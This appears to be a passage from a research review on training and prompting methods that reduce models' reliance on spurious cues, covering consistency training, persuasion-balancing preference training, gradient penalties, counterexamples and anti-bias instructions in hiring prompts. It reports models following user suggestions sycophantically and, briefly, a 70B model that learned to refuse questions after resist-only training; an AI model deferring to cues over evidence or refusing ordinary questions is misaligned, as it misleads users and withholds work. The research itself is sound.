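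Every method reduced the influence of the trained cue, but most reduced the influence of the other cues much less. BCT made both models more likely to follow the distracting argument, with Llama's rate rising from 50.9% to 74.3%. RMCT did best on the other cues, but much of its lead on Gemma came from the trained model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of uncued questions. A model that favours D will seem to resist any cue that points to A, B or C. RMCT still led on Llama after the researchers accounted for such tendencies.

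They also fine-tuned a control version of each model on its own answers, with no cue in the prompts. On Gemma, this alone produced two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, so much of BCT's effect there may not come from the paired prompts. On Llama, the control followed the cue slightly more than before fine-tuning.

### Right and wrong cues lose influence together

To see whether training reduced reliance on right and wrong cues equally, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training, and added a cue for either the right answer or a different wrong answer. With ACT, the share of these questions on which Gemma followed the cue fell from 66% to 9% for right cues and from 58% to 4% for wrong ones. With RMCT, Llama's share fell from 58% to 5% for right cues and from 56% to 5% for wrong ones. Across all four methods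 and both models, the drop for right cues minus the drop for wrong cues ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

A broader test pooled all six phrasings and four positions of the cue. In seven of the eight combinations of method and model, training reduced how often the model followed correct cues by 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as it reduced how often the model followed misleading ones, well above the limit of one half for a selective fix. In the eighth, BCT on Llama, training barely reduced how often the model followed misleading cues but still made it follow correct ones less often.

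Correct cues lose influence because all four methods reach their lowest loss, or have nothing left to correct, when the cue makes no difference. In the earlier example of 100 questions, correct cues moved the model from a wrong answer to the right one on 20. BCT would take the model's uncued answers as targets, so it would train the model to return to its mistakes on those 20 questions. The same thing happened in the experiment, where the BCT target disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of the 239 questions with a correct suggestion for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

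A suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, so a model can distinguish good suggestions from bad ones only if it already has some information about the question. The untrained models did have a little, since they followed correct cues somewhat more often than wrong ones on questions they had answered incorrectly. Consistency training does not reward a model for building on that information.

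### Moving the cue

All the training cues came before the question. When the researchers moved the cue, most of the improvement disappeared. The table gives the percentage of misleading-cue following that each method removed at four cue positions. A negative number means following increased.

| | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
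| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

Only RMCT on Llama kept most of its effect when the cue came at the end of the prompt. The last two figures for RMCT on Gemma are again largely due to that model's tendency to answer D, and they fall to 18% and 10% under a stricter count. Position mattered even among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, so the pattern isn't explained by cues after the options being stronger to begin with. ACT reduced how often Llama followed these cues by 82% when they came before the options and by 17% when they came after. Wording mattered less than position, since new phrasings lost about as much influence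 as familiar ones.

One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so a cue at the end cannot affect how they process the question before it. Training with the cue first could teach a model to keep the cue from affecting how it processes the question, which does not help when the cue comes after the question.

Tests inside the models suggest that training reduces errors without blocking the path from the cue to the answer. A few attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the cue to the answer. For errors that remained after training, the researchers replaced these heads' output with their output on the uncued prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the method and model. The same replacement corrected 82% of the errors in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama, while replacing the output of randomly chosen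 heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

For ACT and AttCT, the change is mainly in layers before these heads. Copying the attention weights from either of two blocks of those layers into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the fixes, while copying the attention weights from the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. Both methods seem to reduce how much of the cue reaches the heads, so a cue that still reaches them can change the answer.

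The fix held up fairly well under further training. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama's rate of following the trained cue rose from 4.2% to 19.2% for RMCT and from 23.6% to 43.4% for ACT. But the same fine-tuning raised the original Llama's rate from 55.5% to 69.9%. After the researchers subtracted that general rise, no method showed a clear relapse.

### Putting correctness into the targets

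If the problem is that the targets ignore whether a cue is right, better targets might solve it. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT with different targets. *Bayes-BCT* assumes the cue is right with probability r. With four options and r = 0.8, it multiplies the model's uncued probability for the cued letter by 0.8 and for each other letter by 0.067, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gave the cued letter a 10% chance without the cue, the target gives it 57%. *Gold-gated BCT* uses the answer key. It keeps the model's uncued answer if that is right, switches to the cued answer if only the cue is right, and discards the question if both are wrong.

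Neither gold-gated targets nor Bayes-BCT made the fix selective. On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced the following of misleading cues by 0.304 and of correct cues by 0.384. The drops were 0.229 and 0.243 with gold-gated targets, and 0.191 and 0.276 with Bayes-BCT at r = 0.8. Both changes preserved more of the following of correct cues, but mainly by weakening the fix for both kinds of cue. On Llama, neither clearly reduced the following of misleading cues.

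Spreading the training cues over all four positions removed 93% of misleading-cue following at the end of the prompt on Gemma and 55% on Llama, although on Llama it roughly halved the training's effect at the front of the prompt. Correct cues still lost more influence than misleading ones. Varied counterexamples can therefore extend a fix to more positions without making it more selective.

These results come from two small models that gave one-letter answers after training on a single type of cue. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before they answer, and reasoning might let a model check a suggestion. There is some evidence that reasoning models have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Tang and Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less with users who suggested the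 correct answer.

### Cues that are right half the time

A reward for correct answers need not punish a model for accepting a good suggestion. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained models with reinforcement learning on questions with two options and a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people choose A". (They are a different team from the one behind *Beyond Reward Hacking*.) The claim was right on half the questions, so it carried no information about the answer. The method also adjusts the reward according to whether the claim was right:

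| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Claim is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Any answer in the required format earns a further 0.1. The researchers gave no bonus for agreeing with a correct claim, to avoid teaching the model to follow the majority. Their stated goal is complete independence from the cue, but the reward slightly favors opposing it. A model with no idea of the answer would average 0.6 by always opposing the claim and 0.25 by always following it. To maximize its reward, a model should choose the majority's option only if it is at least 61% sure the option is right.

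Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry questions, then tested it on 432 questions from other subjects. The table shows the model's accuracy (%), including when questions contained appeals to authority, a cue not used in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0 | 84.4 |
| Right majority claim | 83.8 | 91.9 |
| Wrong majority claim | 70.1 | 83.3 |
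| Right authority claim | 82.5 | 87.9 |
| Wrong authority claim | 73.1 | 75.6 |

For majority claims, the training seems to have reduced the harm from wrong claims without removing the benefit of right ones. A wrong claim now lowers accuracy by 1.1 points compared with no cue, down from 6.9, while a right claim still raises it by about 7. The results for authority claims are less encouraging. Accuracy rose with both right and wrong claims, but by less than it rose without a cue, so a wrong claim now lowers accuracy by 8.8 points instead of 3.9. In a separate test with only correct endorsements, the accuracy gain from an endorsement grew from 7.3 to 12.7 points. With a few hundred questions, differences of a few points could be chance.

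The largest reported gain is for a third cue, irrelevant personal information, where accuracy in the misleading condition rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. That figure needs checking because the untrained model's results for this cue are almost identical on the validation and test sets, even though the sets cover different subjects. Training did not make the model more resistant to the order of the options, a more structural cue.

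When the researchers trained the model only on wrong majority claims, it kept its original answer more often under wrong claims (84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%) but less often under right ones (71.2%, down from 90.4%). It had learned to treat the majority's support for an answer as a sign that the answer was wrong, much as the reward models in the previous section could learn to treat a list as a fault. When the researchers kept the balanced claims but removed the extra rewards and penalties tied to the claim, the model kept its original answer under wrong claims only 65.8% of the time. Making the cue uninformative therefore did little by itself, and most of the improvement depended on a reward that favours resistance.

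Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on written examples of independent reasoning. In a sample of 50 responses, this model used phrases about thinking independently in 89% but actually checked the answer in only 12%. The model trained with reinforcement learning used such phrases in 72% of its responses and checked the answer in 91%.

### Learning when to be persuaded

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models to be selective about when they give way. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated alternative replies at each turn, some from a prompt to hold firm and some from a prompt to agree. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to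 the same turn, which favored holding firm when the other speaker was wrong and giving way when that speaker was right.

They compared training on both kinds of example with training on only one. They tested on new dialogues, half of which pushed a correct answer towards a wrong one and half the reverse. The figures are accuracy (%).

| | Llama-3.1-8B, keep a right answer | Llama-3.1-8B, adopt a right answer | Llama-3.1-70B, keep a right answer | Llama-3.1-70B, adopt a right answer |
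|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Models trained only to resist largely stopped accepting corrections, a drawback similar to that of consistency training. In some runs, the 70B model learned to refuse questions. After balanced training, which used both kinds of example, the 8B model (the same Llama model that Gupta and colleagues used) kept far more of its right answers and became no worse at accepting better ones. The test dialogues came from the same process as the training data, so this result probably overstates the improvement. On separate questions with persuasive misinformation, the 70B model adopted the false claim 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training, so balanced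 training made it somewhat less resistant than resist-only training did.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used a simple statistical model to predict when the balanced 8B model would change its answer, with 96% accuracy. The only significant features were the probability the 8B model assigned to its own answer and the probability it assigned to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect, nor did whether the alternative was correct, once those two probabilities were accounted for. The 8B model had learned to compare the answers and choose the more plausible one, so its selectivity depends on its existing knowledge.

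Gold-gated BCT also used correct answers but did not make models selective. This may be partly because BCT shows a model only the reply to imitate, while a preference pair shows a good and a bad reply to the same turn. Gupta and colleagues point to a benchmark by Yang and Yeung in which preference training taught models when to accept persuasion, but supervised training on the same targets did not. The debates also contained arguments, which give a model more to assess than a bare suggestion.

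### Matching responses only where a detail is irrelevant

Requests for advice, unlike trivia questions, usually have no answer key, so Demir and colleagues labelled the prompts instead of the answers. Of their 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, 1,737 call for the same response (cooking instructions, for example), 379 call for a response that uses the detail (notable female or male filmmakers), and 466 allow either (advice before a blind date).

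For pairs where the detail is irrelevant, they wanted equally good responses without requiring identical wording. Their method, *reward expectation matching*, compares the scores that a reward model gives to the two sets of responses. Let μ be the average score of responses to one prompt and μ′ the average for the other. The simplest version adds a training signal that reduces

½(μ − μ′)².

The weakness is that reward models don't score responses to different prompts on a common scale. The one in this study scored an identical response higher under the white version of a prompt 69% of the time and under the male version 74% of the time. A gap between μ and μ′ may therefore reflect the prompt's effect on the score rather than the quality of the responses.

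The improved version scores both sets of responses under the same prompt. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ responses to them, r the reward model, E an average over responses, and τ a rule that swaps words such as "she" and "he". The objective is then

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Suppose x comes from a woman and x′ from a man. If advice written for the woman averages 7 under her prompt, and advice written for the man averages 5 under the same prompt after the words have changed, the first term is ½ × 2² = 2. It reaches zero when the reward model gives both sets of advice the same average score under her prompt. The signal lowers the higher-scoring side as well as raising the other, so it could in principle make good advice worse. The ordinary reward for helpfulness is kept to counter this.

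Demir and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, first training only on pairs where the detail is irrelevant. Ordinary reinforcement learning made responses more helpful but increased the differences between groups. Three AI judges rated it worst on all four measures of equal treatment: substance, assumed ability, tone and unrequested remarks about identity. The improved version of reward expectation matching received the highest overall judge score, with a similar gain in helpfulness. No method kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning.

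Matching the probabilities of each next word, a method closer to consistency training, did well on multiple-choice fairness tests but poorly on open-ended requests. After this training, a model told a white user that race has no bearing on saving money, but gave a Black user a list of Black-led organisations and statistics about Black savers. Small differences in word probabilities can add up over a long reply, and a test with one-letter answers would not reveal this.

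To test selectivity, the researchers trained on a mixture, applying the matching signal only to pairs where the detail is irrelevant. The judges' scores showed more equal treatment than after ordinary training when the detail was irrelevant, and the quality of responses that needed the detail stayed near its starting level instead of falling as it did under ordinary training. But the judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair, and the multiple-choice and yes-or-no results were less favourable. The gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grew as much as under ordinary training. On questions where the right answer does treat groups differently, the model trained with the improved version gave fewer correct answers than the ordinarily trained model.

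## Does constraining a model's explanation change what it relies on?

Counterexamples and consistency training both require a second version of the input in which the cue is different or absent. An explanation constraint needs only the original input and a person to mark the parts that should not matter.

The constraint applies a penalty to *attributions*, which are scores for how much each part of an input affected the output. If a model's attributions describe its behaviour accurately, correcting them should also correct the behaviour. Several teams have tested this by using the same human annotations both to constrain attributions and to make counterexamples.

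### The gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used *input gradients* as attributions. An input gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. Their training loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂(Σₖ log p_nk)/∂x_nd)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

- The "right answers" term is the usual classification loss. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, so the term is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability p.
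- The "right reasons" term uses the marks. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Each marked feature adds the square of its gradient to the loss.
- The last term keeps the model's weights θ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

For example, a positive restaurant review might have two features, x₁ for how favourable the opinion is and x₂ for how much the review talks about ambiance, both equal to 1. Model A scores reviews with x₁ + 3x₂, so it uses the ambiance cue, and model B scores them with 4x₁. Both give this review a score of 4, which a logistic model converts to a probability of 0.982 for "positive", so the "right answers" term is 0.018 for both. If a person has marked x₂, the squared gradient is 3² × (1 − 2 × 0.982)² ≈ 8.4 for A and zero for B. With λ₂ at 0.0001, as in the experiments, the last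 term is 0.0010 for A and 0.0016 for B, so training would slightly favour A without the mark.

Ross and colleagues chose to penalize large gradients on irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be. They recommend raising the penalty's weight, λ₁, until the penalty term is about equal to the prediction loss. The usual approach of choosing the weight that gives the best accuracy on held-out data can fail when those data contain the same unwanted cue as the training data.

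The researchers tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test set. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares and applied the penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%.

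In another experiment, two rules fitted every label, as in the eight restaurant reviews. The network could check whether an image's four corner pixels matched or whether three pixels along the top edge all differed. Without marks, it always learned the corner rule, but when the researchers marked the corners, it learned the top-edge rule. They had to mark about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or only 50 if every training batch included marked images.

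### What the penalty leaves free

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a training example, so penalizing it does not directly restrict the effect of a larger change. Suppose x₂ is 1 for reviews that mention ambiance and 0 for the rest, and a network adds 3(3x₂² − 2x₂³) to its score for "positive". Mentioning ambiance then raises the score by 3, as it did in the first model above. But the expression's slope is 18x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero on every training review even though the network relies on the cue as much as the first model did.

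*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for Gaussian processes, a method for fitting flexible curves. Even if the curve is flat in the direction of the cue at every training point, its value can still change as the cue moves further from those points. Making the whole curve very smooth prevents this, but also limits how sharply it can respond to the features that matter.

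The same thing happened in a small neural network with two input features, one of them a cue. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the cue close to each training point, but it curved between those points. Strong smoothing straightened it. Training that varied the cue over a range of values gave a nearly straight boundary without smoothing.

### Turning the marks into counterexamples

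Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed another use for the marks. Their method, CAIPI, selects an example and shows a user the model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, a tool that removes parts of an input at random and fits a simple linear model to the effect on the prediction. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights an irrelevant part of the example, the user marks that part. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training set, with the same label and a different value for the marked part.

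The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or taken from another example of the same class. Taking it from the same class would do little against a cue that all examples in the class share, since the copies would still contain it.

A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ shows why the copies work. Suppose the user marks the second feature, and CAIPI makes copies with the values (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.9). If both copies lie exactly on the classifier's margin, they have the same score, so w₁ + 0.2w₂ = w₁ + 0.9w₂ and w₂ is zero. The copies compare scores across a large change in the cue, while a gradient measures the effect of a very small one. A network whose gradient for the cue is zero only at the original training points would score the copies differently.

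Teso and Kersting compared the two uses of the marks, the gradient penalty and counterexamples, on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of corner squares. A simulated user marked every square correctly. Test accuracy was 48% with ordinary training, 85% with the gradient penalty and 82% with one counterexample per training image. With three or five counterexamples per image, accuracy exceeded 85%, but the training set was several times larger.

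### When the marks are few or wrong

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide such methods into four steps: selecting an example, explaining the prediction, obtaining feedback and revising the model. They compared six methods, including the gradient penalty and CAIPI's counterexamples. On images of clothing with squares in the corners, an ordinary network scored 58.3%. The gradient penalty raised this to 89.4% and counterexamples to 87.7%, about the same as a network trained without squares (89.1%). A method that rewarded attributions on the clothing, without penalizing those on the square, scored 58.2%, so a network can attend to the clothing and still use the square.

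The researchers also varied the quality of the marks. The table shows the change in test accuracy on the clothing pictures, in percentage points relative to ordinary training. The "decomposition penalty" replaces gradients with a different attribution method.

| | Whole square marked | Half the square marked | Irrelevant area marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
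| Decomposition penalty | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |

When only half the square was marked, counterexamples did badly because the other half still revealed the answer in every copy, but the gradient penalty kept most of its benefit. The penalty also needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the cue, considerably fewer than counterexamples did.

The decomposition penalty improved accuracy by 12.2 points even when the marks covered neither the square nor the clothing. On the digits, accuracy rose by 17.8 points with these meaningless marks and by 18.2 with correct ones. Most of the penalty's benefit therefore came from something other than the human feedback, and a test with only correct marks would not have shown this.

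Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the marked area a model's attributions highlighted. On the clothing pictures, the gradient penalty reduced this share from 25.0% to zero when measured with input gradients, the attribution method used in training. The share fell proportionally less with two other methods, from 34.8% to 24.2% with Grad-CAM (which uses a network's internal image features) and from 57.6% to 27.4% with LIME, so some of the improvement was specific to the method used in training.

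No method improved accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, some of which show coloured patches beside the lesion. A version of the penalty that used Grad-CAM cut the share of the patches that was highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%, as measured by Grad-CAM itself, but accuracy on images without patches stayed at 88.4%. After training with the gradient penalty, attributions highlighted dark corners in some photographs, a cue that nobody had marked, so penalizing one cue does not stop a network from using another.

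### Searching for the most damaging change

Average accuracy can also hide a change in what a model relies on. Heo and colleagues therefore measured worst-group accuracy on photographs of skin lesions and on photographs of plant leaves, where networks had learned to judge a leaf's health from the background. They marked the coloured patches and the backgrounds, and used the marks in four ways:

- The gradient penalty works as in Ross and colleagues' loss.
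- Random noise is the simplest perturbation method. It adds noise to the marked pixels during training and keeps the label.
- Worst-case search looks for the change to the marked pixels that most increases the model's error, then trains on the changed image.
- Output bounds come from calculating how far the model's output could move as the marked pixels vary over a range. Training then improves the worst result in that range.

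They also tested digits paired with a decoy image that took up half the picture and revealed the label during training. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%).

| | Digits with decoy | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Output bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
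| Gradient penalty and worst-case search | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

On the two real datasets, worst-case search and output bounds beat the best existing explanation constraint by 3 to 10 points. The researchers had no leaf photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the test backgrounds with a uniform colour, which favours methods that change the background. On skin lesions, the gradient penalty barely changed average accuracy (77.3% before, 76.4% after), in line with Friedrich and colleagues' result. But it raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% and lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method scored 69.6% on those benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers.

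Random noise is the closest of these methods to CAIPI's random replacements, and it was much weaker than worst-case search. Heo and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has one noisy relevant feature and D irrelevant ones, each of which reveals the label exactly in training. Training with random noise gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D), where K measures how precise that feature is. If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 with 90. Independent noise in 90 pixels largely averages out, so a model can still detect the cue by combining them.

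The results on the decoy digits show why the methods complement each other. The network's typical sensitivity to the decoy was 0.0023 after training with the gradient penalty and 6.7 after training with output bounds. But relative to its sensitivity to the digit, its sensitivity to the decoy was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with output bounds. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to everything, including the digit. Output bounds kept the network sensitive to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy. Combining the penalty with either worst-case search or output bounds raised worst-group accuracy to about 95%.

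### Highlighted words

In text tasks, people usually highlight the words that support the right answer, and training pushes the model's attributions towards those words and away from the rest. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had undervalued such highlights by testing only on data like the training set. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (2021), they found that training with highlights for sentiment analysis significantly improved performance on data from other sources but made little difference on data from the original source.

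Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022; a different Joshi from the one in Joshi and He) examined this in more detail in *ER-TEST*. They trained a language model on short film reviews and compared ways of computing attributions and matching them to highlights. The table gives accuracy (%) for the matching loss that did best overall on sentiment.

| | Short film reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
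|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Highlights, gradient attributions | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Highlights, attention attributions | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Word list, gradient attributions | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

Highlights made no difference on the training source but improved accuracy on the others. On natural language inference, gradient attributions with the same loss raised the score on a new dataset from 46.2 to 52.4. The averages come from three runs, some of which varied widely. The results also depend heavily on the design, as accuracy on long film reviews fell to 74.7% with attributions from a separately trained model and a different matching loss.

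The word list in the last row contains general sentiment words that a program can apply to every review, so nobody has to mark each review by hand. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a way to get the marks from large language models instead.

Highlighting also takes fairly little time. Annotators took about 110 seconds to highlight a short review whose label they already knew, and about 140 seconds to label a new one. On average, 30 minutes of highlighting improved the model about as much as 24 hours of labelling. The film-review edits by Kaushik and colleagues took about five minutes each, though those reviews were longer. But more highlights did not always help. Models with highlights on 5% of the training reviews often did better than those with highlights on 15% or 50%.

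It is unclear whether these gains come from greater reliance on the highlighted words. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports that this kind of training does not normally make models rely on the words people consider important. Greater reliance on those words did not predict better accuracy on new kinds of data, and forcing models to rely on them more lowered it. The penalty may help partly by making the model smoother. Ross and colleagues note that shrinking all input gradients, without human marks showing which are irrelevant, can improve generalization.

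### Better-looking explanations, similar behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared how these methods affect explanations with how they affect behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the item of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images.

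Every method used the same outline of the clothing. One used it to make extra training images of the item on a plain background. Two others constrained attributions, one by penalizing those outside the outline and the other by rewarding a match with its shape. The extra images raised accuracy on test pictures with random cues by up to 4.8 points on average, and the attribution constraints raised it by at most 1.6. The constraints had a much larger effect on the explanations, raising the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 points on average.

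The researchers then tested the networks on the clothing alone and on the cue alone. For patches and for backgrounds that usually matched the item, training with the extra images made the networks rely more on the clothing and less on the cue. The attribution constraints had smaller and less consistent effects. Explanations improved most clearly under attribution methods similar to the one used in training, as in the study by Friedrich and colleagues. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

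These constraints may have been fairly weak. The penalty outside the outline was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend making the two about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small weights changed the explanations and larger ones added little. They also planted all the cues and used only one attribution method in training, so natural cues or other methods could give different results.

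Checking whether an explanation is faithful also does not determine what a model should rely on. The researchers measured faithfulness by changing the pixels with the highest attribution scores first and recording how soon the network's answer changed. An explanation that identifies the important pixels should score well, so one that points to the patch is faithful if the network relies on the patch. When backgrounds matched the clothing 95% of the time, the extra training images improved accuracy and increased reliance on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. Changing the cue and recording the answer is a more direct test of reliance than either kind of score.

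### When a constraint is the better choice

A constraint is most useful when someone can mark a cue but has no good way to edit it out. Counterexamples need a plausible replacement for the cue, and Ross and colleagues point out that each domain needs its own rules for making one. In a patient's record, for example, a random blood pressure might be impossible given the other readings. A constraint such as a gradient penalty needs no replacement value. Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a table of tumour measurements plus four irrelevant flower measurements that predicted the label. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower data from the test set. With the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with and without the flower data.

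The colour cast in Dembinsky and colleagues' images is harder to remove. Putting the clothing on a plain background leaves the cast on the clothing, so the extra images helped less. The attribution constraints were more competitive there, but their gains were still small and inconsistent. They also could not use the outline to isolate the cue, because the tinted clothing lay inside it.

Marks can also be worth using when they are scarce or incomplete, because the gradient penalty worked well with only a few dozen marked images or with only half the square marked. If a developer can also vary the marked features, Heo and colleagues' results support combining that variation with the marks.

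Another advantage is that a person can mark a feature in some examples but not others. A developer could mark a patient's sex in a question about a sprained wrist but not in one about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. In principle, this could produce a selective fix, although the comparisons above did not test for one. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the related aim of removing spurious correlations that a model picks up in fine-tuning while keeping the underlying factors.

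All of these methods need a cue that someone can locate in the input. A person can mark a corner square or the word "ambiance", but not a reply's length or vagueness, which are properties of the whole text. Such cues are easier to describe in words, for example in an instruction to ignore them.

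## How well does telling a model to ignore a cue work?

An instruction needs no training data and no access to a model's weights. A user only has to add a sentence to the prompt.

The instruction works only if the model can recognise the cue, notice that it is affecting the answer, and discount it by the right amount. The model has to recognise the cue even in forms the user did not name, such as "atmosphere" when the instruction mentions only "ambiance". To discount the cue correctly, the model has to estimate what it would have answered without the cue. A model that discounts too little still follows the cue, and one that discounts too much may become biased against it or ignore useful information as well.

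### Short statements in simple decisions

Early results were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. "Yes" was always the good outcome for that person. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender, which gave 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes".

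The discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of "yes" between a group and 60-year-old white men. A score of 1.0 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. Without an instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and was less favourable to people over 60.

Tamkin and colleagues then added short statements to the end of the prompt. They told the model either that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, or that the personal details were included because of a technical quirk and it should imagine a profile without them. With either statement, the average score was about 0.15, which would move a probability of 0.50 only to 0.54. The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model had not simply started giving everyone the same answer. But each description was only a paragraph long, and they warned that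 longer documents such as résumés could give different results.

### Real résumés and company descriptions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed only the name and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest a different race or gender, then asked models whether to interview the candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

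Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a stronger warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against favouring or disfavouring any group;
- a request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions;
- a long statement of fair hiring principles, which warned that a model might favour one group even with good intentions.

With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The gaps in interview rates, averaged over all four instructions, were close to zero, and below 2 percentage points for the open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the three commercial models selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. The gap for Mistral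 Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the conditions, average gaps reached 12 points, and gaps for a single instruction reached 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which suggests that this language was not the cause. A description of Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

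Since every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, these figures show how much bias remained, without showing how much the instruction had removed.

The models also responded to indirect signs of race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but an edit that targeted race inside the models reduced the gap.

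In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added such signs (languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies) to anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore. The models they tested could identify ethnicity and gender from these details with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) above 0.9. Across 18 models, hiring decisions tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found is not universal. Asking for an explanation sometimes made the disparities larger.

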